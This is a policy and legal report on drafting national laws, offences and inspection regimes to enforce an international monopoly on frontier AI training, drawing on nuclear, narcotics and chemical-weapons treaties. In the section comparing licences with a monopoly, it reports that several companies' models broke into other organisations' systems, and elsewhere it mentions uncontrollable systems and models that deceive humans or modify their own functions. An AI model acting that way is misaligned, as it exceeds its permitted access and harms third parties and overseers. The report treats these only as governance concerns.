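# National legislation and regulators enforcing an international monopoly on frontier AI development

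## An exclusive international AI developer and why it needs national law

Under a proposed international monopoly on frontier AI development, one international body would train the most powerful AI models, and its member states would ban everyone else from doing so. Advocates fear that competing companies will build a system nobody can control, and they want frontier development to happen in a single, heavily guarded place. The proposals date from 2023 onward. As of early December 2026, no state has signed such a treaty, and no such body exists.

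An international monopoly on frontier AI development would need both a treaty and national laws. The treaty would create the body that holds the monopoly (the "international developer") and oblige member states to prevent others from developing frontier AI. National statutes would then have to turn that obligation into rules for companies, universities, cloud providers and individuals, with a regulator to apply the rules and courts to punish breaches. The best-known proposal covers only the treaty.

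### Training, weights and compute thresholds

A current AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how a network of simple calculations turns an input into an output. Training software finds good values for the weights by repeatedly running data through the network, measuring the error and adjusting the weights slightly. The trained weights are stored in a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. A state that wants to keep a dangerous model out of circulation therefore does best to act before training finishes.

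Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that a chip performs. OpenAI has never published the figure for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, but outside estimates put it at about 2×10^25 FLOP. The Nvidia H100, an AI chip, performs at most 989 trillion operations a second in the half-precision format common in AI work. At that speed, one H100 would need more than 600 years to train GPT-4, and ten thousand would need a little over three weeks. Real runs take longer because chips do not run at full speed throughout. Lawyers and engineers also use the H100 as a unit: a cluster of "16 H100-equivalents" is any group of AI chips with the computing power of sixteen H100s.

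A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a legal rule applies. Frontier training is training above the threshold set by a treaty, and an unauthorized model is one that someone other than the international developer trained above that threshold.

Computation is a crude proxy for danger, as those who propose thresholds acknowledge. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that they would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but that nobody can reliably predict this before training. Computation can be estimated in advance, and it depends on expensive chips that inspectors can find and count. But as algorithms improve, a model trained under the same limit becomes more capable. Scher and colleagues rely on a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level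 of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If the trend holds, a model as able as GPT-4, which took about twenty times 10^24 FLOP, would fit under a limit of 10^24 in less than three years. Progress also comes in jumps. By an estimate they cite, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven. A threshold set in statute would therefore soon be out of date unless somebody had the power to change it.

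### Two proposals, and where governments stand

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) sets out the plan that most clearly calls for a monopoly. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train advanced models. It would work in one isolated facility, or possibly a small network of laboratories. It would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4 and move to more capable ones only after showing the earlier ones to be safe. Members would share the benefits.

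Everyone else would face a moratorium on training runs above a set size, for which the authors suggest 10^24 FLOP. If estimates for GPT-4 are right, that is about a twentieth of the computation used to train it. GPT-4 was already on sale when the paper appeared, so the moratorium would have restricted existing practice from the start. A footnote offers a softer version with two thresholds. Developers above the lower threshold would face audits and reporting duties from the country where they work, and the law would prohibit training above the higher one by default.

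Each member would order the cloud-computing companies on its territory, which rent out the chips that most AI firms use, to block training runs above the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues think this needs no new monitoring at home, because providers already track the size of their customers' runs for business reasons. That may be true for rented chips, but an order to cloud providers would not stop a developer that trains on its own machines. They partly address this with a second, longer-term measure, in which members would track AI chips and control their export. They also cite a 2023 estimate that fewer than a hundred organisations, and probably about thirty, could gather enough chips for a leading model. Monitoring so few organisations looks feasible, at least until chips become cheaper.

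In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) extended the idea by pairing MAGIC with a global cap on training computation, which they believed would let the consortium work on safety without having to race anyone.

The proposal does not include a law to establish the cap or the consortium. Hausenloy and colleagues state in their abstract and conclusion that they do not address political feasibility or the "specific legislative strategies and rules" that a ban would require. They propose that the United States and a few other countries first impose their own moratoria, which would then lead to a treaty. The facility itself would also depend on national law, because its scientists would risk prison for leaking secrets and only a state can imprison people. The host country, which they suggest could be somewhere like Singapore, would have to make such leaks a crime, and every other member would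 need a similar law for scientists who return home.

Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in every field, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Their draft agreement of November 2025 uses the same 10^24 FLOP threshold as MAGIC, but it bans training above that level for everybody and creates no developer. It includes a globally monitored AI project only as one of several conditions that might justify lifting the ban. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and large chip clusters would have to be in monitored facilities.

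Unlike MAGIC, the draft also has a rule for existing models. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many with weights that anyone can download. They see no practical way to stop people from using those, so they limit further training of older models to 10^23 FLOP.

The two designs require different national laws. A law implementing the MIRI draft would ban everyone from training above the threshold, except where the draft's technical body grants an exception, for example for self-driving cars or medical technology. A law implementing MAGIC would have to exempt one named body from a criminal ban that applies to everyone else, and set the terms on which that body may do the otherwise banned work in that country.

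Governments are far from adopting either text. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'*. Leaders of more than 20 countries, not including the United States or China, had just called for binding safety measures. Days later the United States and China agreed to hold talks by November, according to Berkowitz's (2026) *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*; "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The agenda for the November meeting in Shenzhen covered testing advanced models, human control and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, but no limit on training. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed there that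 humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement records this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the US Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a ban on superintelligence, and a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, has the same aim. At a summit in Barbados in late November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. On 1 December Hungary's technology minister urged the European Union to initiate an international agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Neither call, as reported, includes an exclusive developer.

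### Why a treaty does not bind companies by itself

A treaty is a contract between states, so it binds the states that join it and not the companies within them. Under the MIRI draft, as is normal for treaties, each party promises not to exceed the limits itself or permit anyone within its jurisdiction to exceed them.

Suppose the United Kingdom ratifies a treaty that limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP but passes no statute to enforce it. A firm in Manchester then trains a model with three times that amount. The United Kingdom has breached the treaty, and the other members can protest or retaliate. The United Kingdom cannot use the gap in its own law as an excuse under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the general code for such agreements. But the firm has committed no offence, the police have no grounds to enter its data centre, and no court can order it to delete the weights.

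In Britain, the strict case, ministers can sign and ratify treaties, but only an act of parliament can change domestic law. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, applied this rule in 1989, after the International Tin Council, a treaty body that traded in tin, ran out of money and its creditors sued the member states. The judges held that the Council's treaty gave the creditors no rights that an English court could enforce.

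Other countries let some treaties work directly as domestic law, which lawyers call direct effect. The Dutch constitution makes treaty provisions binding on everyone once they are published, if their content can bind everyone, and gives them priority over conflicting statutes. The United States Constitution counts treaties as part of the supreme law of the land, but American courts enforce a treaty as domestic law only if it needs no further legislation. Whether a clause has direct effect depends mainly on whether a judge could decide a case with that clause alone. "No person shall train a model above 10^24 FLOP" might pass this test. "Each member shall make such training a crime" would not, because it is an instruction to a legislature and leaves the penalty open.

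Direct effect would help very little here, even in the Netherlands. Criminal courts can punish an act only if the law had already made it an offence and set a penalty. A chip register needs an office to keep it, and inspectors need a legal right to enter sites. Every member would have to provide these through implementing legislation, the national law that turns treaty duties into rules for people and companies.

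Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as proof that the world can agree to give up a dangerous technology. Scher and colleagues use the same treaty to show how national law puts such an agreement into effect. After the United States ratified the protocol, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to ban the substances, and it was this amendment that American manufacturers had to obey. Scher and colleagues also cite the American statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention.

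### An example treaty

There is no negotiating text to test national laws against, so this report uses the five invented articles below, which it calls the example treaty. No government or institute has proposed it in this form, but its figures come from the MAGIC paper and the MIRI draft.

1. Only the international developer may train an AI model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
2. Each member makes it a crime for anyone else to do so, and a crime to supply computing for such training knowingly.
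3. Each member registers every cluster of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents on its territory.
4. Each member admits the treaty body's inspectors to those clusters.
5. The treaty body may lower the threshold in Article 1.

Article 1 establishes the monopoly and is the only article that a court might apply without further legislation, in a country where treaties have direct effect. Article 2 is a stricter version of the order that MAGIC's members would give to cloud providers. The word "knowingly" protects providers that rent out chips in good faith, but it also gives them a reason not to ask what their customers are doing, unless national law requires them to.

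Article 3 of the example treaty requires only a register of clusters above 16 H100s, whereas the MIRI draft would move chips above that threshold into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few private individuals own that many. Running continuously at full speed, they would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. An illegal developer would have to combine many clusters of that size, which the register is meant to reveal. Article 4 obliges the state to let inspectors in, but data centres usually belong to companies, which can refuse entry unless a statute gives inspectors the right to enter. The example treaty has no article on deployment, so it leaves open who would supervise the international developer's own models once people start using them.

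Article 5 lowers the limit over time to account for better algorithms, as Hausenloy and colleagues suggest. The MIRI draft gives its technical body a similar power. In an emergency, the director-general may change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, approves it. The example treaty has no such safeguard, which makes it a hard test for national law. If the treaty body lowered the threshold to 5×10^23 FLOP between March and June and the national statute followed automatically, a firm could lawfully train a model with 8×10^23 FLOP in March and commit a crime by repeating the run in June.

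## Reserving frontier training by ban, licence or exclusive right

Legislatures restrict dangerous activities in three main ways. A ban with no exceptions makes the activity a crime for everyone. Under Britain's Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001, anyone who placed a cloned embryo in a woman faced up to ten years in prison, and no official could give permission. A licensing system forbids the activity without permission, but any applicant who meets the published conditions can get a licence, and rejected applicants can usually ask a court to review the decision. Most countries regulate nuclear power stations this way. An exclusive right belongs to one body named in law, and nobody else can apply for it. Post offices in many countries once had the exclusive right to carry letters.

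The example treaty requires an exclusive right. Article 1 allows only the international developer to train above 10^24 FLOP, so a member that licensed even a careful company would breach it. Setting up a licence and granting it only to the developer would be a poor substitute, because rejected companies could demand equal treatment in court, and a national regulator could withdraw permission from a body that the members control jointly.

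In most member states the statute would look much like a plain ban, because the developer would work in only one or a few host countries. But it would need a narrow exception for citizens who work for the developer abroad. If Sweden made it a crime for Swedes to take part in frontier training anywhere in the world, with no exception, a Swedish engineer at the developer's laboratory in Singapore would be committing a crime.

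### Fissile material and opium

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima. Section 4 made it unlawful for any person to produce fissile material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) or to own a plant for producing it. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, became the exclusive owner of those plants. Section 5 gave the Commission ownership of all fissile material in the country and promised compensation to anyone who lost property as a result. The Act exempted the Commission from the prohibitions by defining "person" to include individuals, companies, universities, foreign governments and every American agency except the Commission.

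The Act also had something like a threshold, because research facilities could stay in private hands if the Commission judged them too slow to make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. The government kept its monopoly while companies ran its plants under contract. General Electric operated the reactors at Hanford, and Union Carbide operated the uranium plants at Oak Ridge. An international AI developer could hire existing companies on similar terms. Wilful breach of the monopoly carried up to five years in prison, with far heavier penalties for anyone who meant to harm the United States. The same section punished attempts and conspiracies.

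Section 8 of the Act is the part most relevant to an AI treaty. In June 1946 the American government had proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry worldwide. Congress therefore provided that a later treaty approved by the Senate, or a later international agreement approved by Congress, would override the Act and the Commission's actions wherever they conflicted with it. The Commission also had to give maximum effect to the policies in any such treaty or agreement. The Soviet Union opposed the plan, and the authority never came into existence. The American government's monopoly over reactors lasted until 1954, when Congress let private companies own them under licence.

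A legislature could copy section 8 into a national AI law before any treaty exists, but the clause only removes conflicting rules. If a treaty moved frontier training from a national agency to the international developer, the clause would end the agency's exclusive right, but the legislature would still have to enact the inspection powers and any offence missing from the older law.

The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs dictates the structure of a national monopoly. A state may forbid opium farming. If it allows the farming, Article 23 requires a government agency to choose the plots, license the farmers and fix how much land each may plant. Farmers must deliver their whole crop to the agency, which must buy and take possession of it within four months of the end of the harvest. Only the agency may import, export, stock or trade opium wholesale, with some exceptions for drug manufacturers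 and medicinal products. Article 28 applies the same system to cannabis, except where farmers grow the plant for fibre, seed or gardening.

The Convention lets many people hold licences to farm opium but gives one agency the exclusive right to trade it. This works for opium because the agency can lock the crop in a warehouse. It would work badly for AI models because anyone who has held the weights may have kept a copy, so the example treaty applies the exclusive right to production instead. The treaty's members would also share a single monopoly, whereas each opium-growing country has its own under the Convention.

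In the United States, a gap between the Convention and national practice lasted for decades. The country joined the Convention in 1967, and for about fifty years the University of Mississippi was the only lawful grower of cannabis for research, under a government contract. When the Drug Enforcement Administration planned to register more growers, Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2018 that both its existing practice and its new plan fell short of the Convention. They found that the agency itself would have to buy the crops and monopolise the wholesale trade, and the agency wrote this into its regulations in December 2020. The lawyers could compare practice with the treaty because the duty in Article 23 was specific. It would be much harder to do this with a treaty that said only "Each member shall control frontier training".

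### Pre-approval, charters and a ban on superintelligence

Current proposals mostly favour licences. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a national regime that would build in stages on the reporting duties then in force. A company would first have to notify its government of a planned frontier run. Later it would also have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear operators write. Eventually a regulator would have to approve each run in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some biological experiments, and would refuse any run whose risks it could not confirm to be low.

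The government would halt runs that broke the rules and could punish the laboratories and data centres involved, depending on their culpability. Before release, the regulator would decide again, based on independent tests of the finished model. A company that refused to take part would lose the right to gather the chips it needs. Belfield thinks the burden would be light, because international rules could concentrate on five to ten very large companies, and only a few firms can carry out such runs, each once or twice a year.

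Belfield's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times that of the example treaty, and he expects it to rise so that the rules continue to cover only a handful of systems. Article 5 of the example treaty instead lowers the threshold. Belfield's regulators would examine each new system as the frontier advances, while the treaty is meant to keep everyone but the international developer below a fixed level of ability.

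The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress on 23 September 2026, combines a ban with a licence. The ban on superintelligence applies to every person and entity. The sponsors changed its wording within three weeks. On 3 September, their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers instead to systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

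Under the earlier wording, a prosecutor might have argued that some models already on sale qualified. Under either wording, nobody can be sure at the start of a training run whether the resulting model will meet the definition. The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans and modify the system's own functions.

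The bill would pause advanced AI and then require a licence for it. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill sets the threshold for advanced AI at 10^25 operations, which a repeat of GPT-4's training would exceed. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

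Under Sanders and Casar's bill, company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Companies could lose their authorisation and forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with the breach. The department could order a dangerous system taken offline, modified or disabled. The bill also provides for a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and cancels its charter.

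This bill would not implement the example treaty. Its charters are open to any qualified company, whereas Article 1 allows only one developer. Its ban on "any person or entity" would also apply to the international developer if it built superintelligence in the United States, unless Congress added an exemption. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere, which fits the MIRI draft better than MAGIC. It was still in committee in early November and will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, but that it had support from employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

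The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposed the bill on the day its sponsors announced it. ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, argues in the statement (ITIF, 2026) that a ban would give up visible medical, scientific and economic gains to avoid largely speculative dangers. He wants safety research to proceed alongside more capable AI. He also expects that China would continue developing AI whatever the United States does, and that a ban would therefore give Beijing an advantage and leave the risks in place.

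The point about China is a strong objection to a law that one country passes alone, and Casar acknowledged that others, including people in the technology industry, had raised it. It would not apply to a treaty that China joined and obeyed. The loss of benefits would remain under any treaty, and a monopoly could make it worse, because only the international developer could deliver benefits that depend on frontier training.

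Other critics object to the regulator. Blaze Media's opinion article *Bern notice* warns that a cabinet department with power over which systems may proceed would be open to political abuse. According to Forkast, a trade publication, in early September all G20 members endorsed principles that advise against new AI-specific regulators. The Alliance for Secure AI, which itself wants an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

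### Drafting the training offence

Article 2 of the example treaty leaves the details of the training offence to the members. An offence might read as follows.

1. A person who starts, carries out or directs the training of an AI model commits an offence if the model's total computation exceeds the threshold in force when that training started, or will exceed it if the training goes to plan.
2. A model's total includes the computation of every earlier run whose weights it builds on, and of every run by people who train it together.
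3. The person must know that the total exceeds or will exceed the threshold, or consciously ignore a serious risk of this.
4. A company commits the offence if someone working for it does so for its benefit, unless the company had reasonable precautions in place.
5. "Person" does not include the international developer or anyone acting on its authority.

The last clause borrows the technique of 1946. It also protects the Swedish engineer in Singapore, and companies that rent chips to the developer. "Person" otherwise covers individuals, companies and universities. As it stands, clause 1 would cover a technician who started a large training run on a manager's orders and knew its size. The Sanders-Casar bill reserves prison for certain decision-makers and for people acting outside a company. This narrower approach seems wiser, because a technician who fears prosecution is less likely to report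 the run.

"Starts" is the most important verb in the draft because ten thousand H100s at full speed would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. A law that took effect only when a training run passed that threshold would usually come too late. A bill before the Illinois General Assembly already defines a developer as anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model.

Prosecutors could use ordinary engineering records to prove how much computation a developer planned to use. Engineers choose the number of weights and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text in advance, and training a common language model takes roughly six FLOP per weight per token. A model with 20 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2×10^24 FLOP.

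An attempt offence covers some conduct before the crime is complete. In English law, an attempt requires intent to commit the crime and an act that is "more than merely preparatory". Buying chips would probably be merely preparatory. Loading the data and a training programme sized for 1.2×10^24 FLOP onto a rented cluster might be enough for an attempt, though a jury would have to decide.

Clause 1 also lets a firm finish a run that was lawful when it started. If the threshold is lowered under Article 5, the new limit applies only to runs that start after it is made public.

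Article 2 does not specify what state of mind a training offence requires. The Atomic Energy Act punished wilful breaches. If the offence required knowledge, managers could escape liability by not counting the computing they used, so clause 3 also covers recklessness, as the Sanders-Casar bill does. Article 2 does require knowledge for suppliers of computing, so they need a separate offence.

Company liability varies more between countries than any other element. American federal courts hold a company responsible for crimes that employees commit in their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. English courts traditionally looked for guilt among the people who direct the company, which made large firms hard to convict. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 avoids this problem by punishing a company that fails to prevent bribery, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent it. Clause 4 follows that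 model. German criminal law applies only to individuals, so Germany would probably impose an administrative fine on the company.

Fines must be large to deter illegal frontier training. A 2025 Senate bill on AI testing sets a minimum fine of $1 million per day of violation, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. At that rate, a company that trained illegally for three weeks would pay $21 million, while Belfield expects frontier training runs to cost billions soon.

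Suppose three firms each spend 4×10^23 FLOP on one shared model. If the law counted each firm's computation separately, none would commit a crime, although the model would have taken 1.2×10^24 FLOP. Under clause 2 all three are guilty if they agreed on the plan, whether they train at the same time over a network or pass the weights from one to the next. If there was no agreement, and the first two firms published their weights and a third continued training them on its own initiative, only the third would commit the offence, and only if it knew or recklessly ignored how much computation had already gone into them. Prosecutors would therefore struggle to prove the offence unless publishers of weights stated how much computation they had used.

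The draft is flawed in how it treats further training. Hospitals, universities and small firms adapt published models with very little extra training. Many of those models already exceed the limit in clause 2, so a student who used 10^18 FLOP to adapt one would commit a serious crime.

The statute needs a separate rule for models finished before it takes effect. Following the MIRI draft, it could ignore the old computation and limit new training to 10^23 FLOP. That limit would have to cover all firms' new training of a model combined, since otherwise twenty firms could each add 9×10^22 FLOP to it in turn. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines are more lenient. Under them, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on its provider's duties only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

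A mistake is harder to judge. Suppose a laboratory plans a run of 9×10^23 FLOP, but hardware fails and it has to repeat 15% of the work, bringing the total to 1.035×10^24 FLOP. The statute should specify whether computation that contributed nothing to the final weights counts towards the limit. If it does, the laboratory is innocent under clause 3 unless it ignored an obvious risk, for instance by planning close to the limit without keeping a running count.

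Some legislatures might prefer an offence that needs no proof of fault. This would push laboratories to stay well below the legal limit on training, but it could also send a careful engineer to prison. It would be better to require laboratories that cross the limit to stop and report it, and to prosecute those who carry on. Training software saves copies of the weights at intervals, so a laboratory could return to a copy from below the limit and delete the later one. Whether keeping the later copy is itself a crime depends on the law about weights.

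### Whether strict licences would do the same job

Supporters of an exclusive right have to explain why licensing several companies would not be safe enough. They start from the possibility that an uncontrollable AI system could do irreparable damage, in which case regulators could not learn from a few accidents as they did with aircraft. Those who consider this possibility speculative, as ITIF does, have little reason to accept the rest of the argument.

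The next step in the argument is that risk rises with the number of developers. If, as a made-up example, each developer independently has a 2% chance a year of losing control of a dangerous system or letting thieves copy it, the annual risk with one developer is 2%. With five, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%, and with ten it is 18.3%.

Events in 2026 give this some support. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. No licensing law governed any of them at the time, so the incidents are weak evidence about licensed firms. The calculation assumes that a monopolist would be as careful as each of the five companies. If the monopolist's risk were 9.6%, the monopoly would not reduce the overall risk. And if each training run carries the danger, one body doing as many runs as the five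 companies would have just as many chances to fail.

Avoiding competition is a better reason for having a single developer, since licensed companies would still be rivals. A company that waited months for extra tests could lose customers to one that did the minimum, and all of them would press the regulator for quick decisions. The international developer would have no lawful competitor within the member states, so it could wait for the tests. A common limit on computation for all licence holders would weaken the pressure on companies, because there would be less to win, but would not remove it. States outside the treaty could also put the international developer under similar pressure.

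Supporters of a monopoly also point out that a regulator deciding whether to license a training run would have to rely on predictions about a model that does not exist yet. But the international developer's board would have no better predictions, so a monopoly can improve safety only by developing models more slowly or having fewer sites to guard.

Opponents worry that a monopoly would make research less diverse. When several companies try different methods, one may find a flaw that another has missed. A single developer could commit everyone to a mistaken approach. According to Gizmodo, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, goes further and argues that superintelligence is safest when every person can direct it. A monopoly could keep some diversity by running competing laboratories, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did from 1952, when it opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore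 that competed with Los Alamos. Independent research below 10^24 FLOP would also remain legal, although it could not test ideas on the largest models.

A monopoly is also a single point of failure, because one theft, one bad director or one government that gained control of the site could compromise the whole enterprise. Even work on centralised projects treats internal safeguards as essential. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends, among other things, board-approved limits on AI systems' authority over research, with oversight that increases as those systems speed up the research. Hausenloy and colleagues allow for a small network of laboratories, which would spread the physical risk but keep every site under the same directors.

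The strongest objection to an exclusive right is that strict licences could provide the same control. ControlAI, a campaign organisation, proposes an independent American regulator to enforce security and safety rules on every company above set thresholds of computation and general ability. If the licences also came with on-site inspectors, a common ceiling and the power to stop a run, the main remaining advantage of a monopoly would be the absence of commercial rivalry. Nobody has measured how much that would improve safety. The best argument for the exclusive right is that regulators under pressure from rich companies will not enforce such licences for long. This is a political prediction, and the international developer would also be subject to politics.

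### Companies already above the threshold

Several companies would be doing forbidden work when the statute took effect, and the government could shut that work down. The companies themselves would survive, because the example treaty has no article on deployment and they could go on selling their existing models. They would lose the prospect of developing better ones, and their investors would ask for compensation, which raises constitutional questions. Their researchers might also move to a country outside the treaty and take their knowledge with them.

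Transferring AI laboratories to the international developer would keep their researchers and chips in one supervised place. Belfield's plan for a US-led partnership, which would carry out frontier training for the United States and its allies, includes a late phase that absorbs the remaining projects. The US Atomic Energy Commission had an easier task when it took over the wartime nuclear programme at the start of 1947, because the government already owned the plants and the contractors stayed. Since AI laboratories belong to private shareholders, a government could buy or nationalise them and then hand them over. The 2025 Senate bill on AI testing would direct officials to study nationalisation as an option for extreme cases. Other members would have to accept that a laboratory's home country would have considerable influence, because it supplied most of the staff and knowledge.

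A transition period would give companies time to adjust. The Single Convention gave states up to 15 years to phase out quasi-medical opium use and 25 years to phase out coca leaf chewing. Such periods would be too long for frontier AI, where the computation needed for a given ability may fall threefold each year. Even a one-year delay would encourage companies to start their largest training runs before the deadline. The Sanders-Casar pause avoids this by taking effect at once.

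A statute implementing the example treaty could require companies to stop training runs above the threshold on the first day and allow more time for everything else. Companies would save the weights and declare them to the national authority, which would hold them under seal until the government and the international developer agreed on terms for transfer. Contracts, staff and buildings could be transferred over a year or two. The immediate stop would be expensive, since a partly trained model has little commercial value and the company would already have paid for most of the computing.

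## The duty to legislate under the Chemical Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540

The closest existing model for Article 2 of the example treaty is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997. It had 193 members when its annual conference opened in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. All of them have promised to pass criminal laws that apply to their own people and companies.

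A duty to legislate is a treaty obligation to enact a law. Article I of the Convention forbids each member ever to develop, make, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. Tuvalu, a Pacific state of about 10,000 people, can meet that obligation by doing nothing. But Article VII also obliges it to pass a law making these acts crimes, and Tuvalu is one of 27 members that have not reported any implementing law. If it has none, it is in breach of the Convention, even though it has hardly any industry to police.

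Treaties vary in how precisely they state the duty to legislate. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 tells each member to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the making of biological weapons, as quoted in CBW Events, which follows the treaty's meetings. Each government decides what is necessary, and may conclude that its existing law is enough. Twenty years later, the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention specified what the national law had to contain.

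### What Article VII requires

Each member must prohibit people and companies on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction, from doing anything that the Convention forbids the state to do, and must enact penal legislation to enforce this. Because the prohibited acts are the ones that Article I forbids to governments, a legislator can copy that list into a statute and add a penalty.

The penal law must also cover what citizens do abroad. If a Norwegian chemist makes sarin, a nerve agent, in a country that has no law against it, Norway must be able to prosecute him. Members must give one another evidence and other legal assistance. Each must set up a National Authority, an office that deals with other members and with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty body in The Hague. Each must tell the OPCW which laws it has passed.

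Copying Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention into criminal law works because nobody may have chemical weapons. The example treaty, however, allows an international developer to do the frontier training that it forbids to everyone else. If members borrowed the wording of Article VII and promised to prohibit on their territory "any activity that this treaty prohibits to a member", the host country would have to prosecute the developer's engineers for frontier training. The treaty therefore needs to exempt the developer, preferably in words that every legislature must copy exactly.

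A monopoly is also harder to defend in a parliament than a ban that applies to everyone. A minister who proposes to imprison chemists for making nerve agents can say that the government has given up the same weapons. Under the example treaty, the minister would propose prison for local researchers who do work that the international developer's staff do lawfully, perhaps on another continent. A vote on the developer's board and a share of its benefits would make the law easier to defend, but small member states would have little influence over either.

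The rule on citizens abroad also needs changes. Outside the country, Article VII covers only natural persons, not companies. This matters little for nerve agents, which a few individuals can make, but an AI company could arrange a forbidden training run on a cluster it owns or rents in a country outside the treaty. Article 2 of the example treaty does not mention conduct abroad. A better version would cover conduct abroad by a member's citizens and by companies incorporated in that member, although subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere would still not be covered.

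A training run can also involve two countries, as when an engineer in Stockholm starts and supervises a run on a cluster abroad. Sweden could treat the engineer's command as an act on its own territory, while the country with the cluster could prosecute whoever supplied the machines. A statute should make it an offence to direct a prohibited run from inside the country, wherever the chips are. Otherwise a defence lawyer could argue that the training happened somewhere else.

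### Declarations and inspections of industry

Under the Convention, any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The definition therefore depends on use rather than on a list of banned substances. For example, a water company may keep tonnes of chlorine to treat water, but an army may not put it in shells. Article VI requires each member to ensure that people in its territory use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes.

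Because inspectors cannot check everyone's intentions, the Convention also lists the chemicals that most need watching in three schedules. Negotiators chose them for their toxicity, their history in warfare and their commercial usefulness, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Fundamental Provisions*. Sarin is on Schedule 1. Phosgene, a gas that killed many soldiers in the First World War and that factories now use to make plastics, is on Schedule 3. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, members must identify the plants that handle these chemicals and declare them to the OPCW. They must also declare many plants that make other organic chemicals.

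Companies own the information but are not parties to the Convention, so national law has to require them to hand it over. According to the UK government, companies in Britain enter their figures, including forecasts, in a secure online database run by the UK National Authority, which passes them to the OPCW. The authority submitted the activities planned for 2026 at Schedule 1 facilities on 20 August 2025, and those at Schedule 2 and 3 sites on 23 September.

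A law on frontier AI could use the same chain to collect forecasts of training runs, but the yearly timetable would be too slow for runs that can pass the limit in about a day. Developers would therefore have to declare a large run shortly before it started and report any change that brought its total close to the limit.

OPCW inspections of declared plants also need a domestic statute, since the owners could otherwise refuse entry. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) says the statute must provide for access to the site, help from the plant's operators and staff, penalties for obstruction, and protection of confidential information. Inspectors need to give only 48 hours' notice of a routine visit to a Schedule 2 plant, so officials must already have the power to enforce access when the notice arrives.

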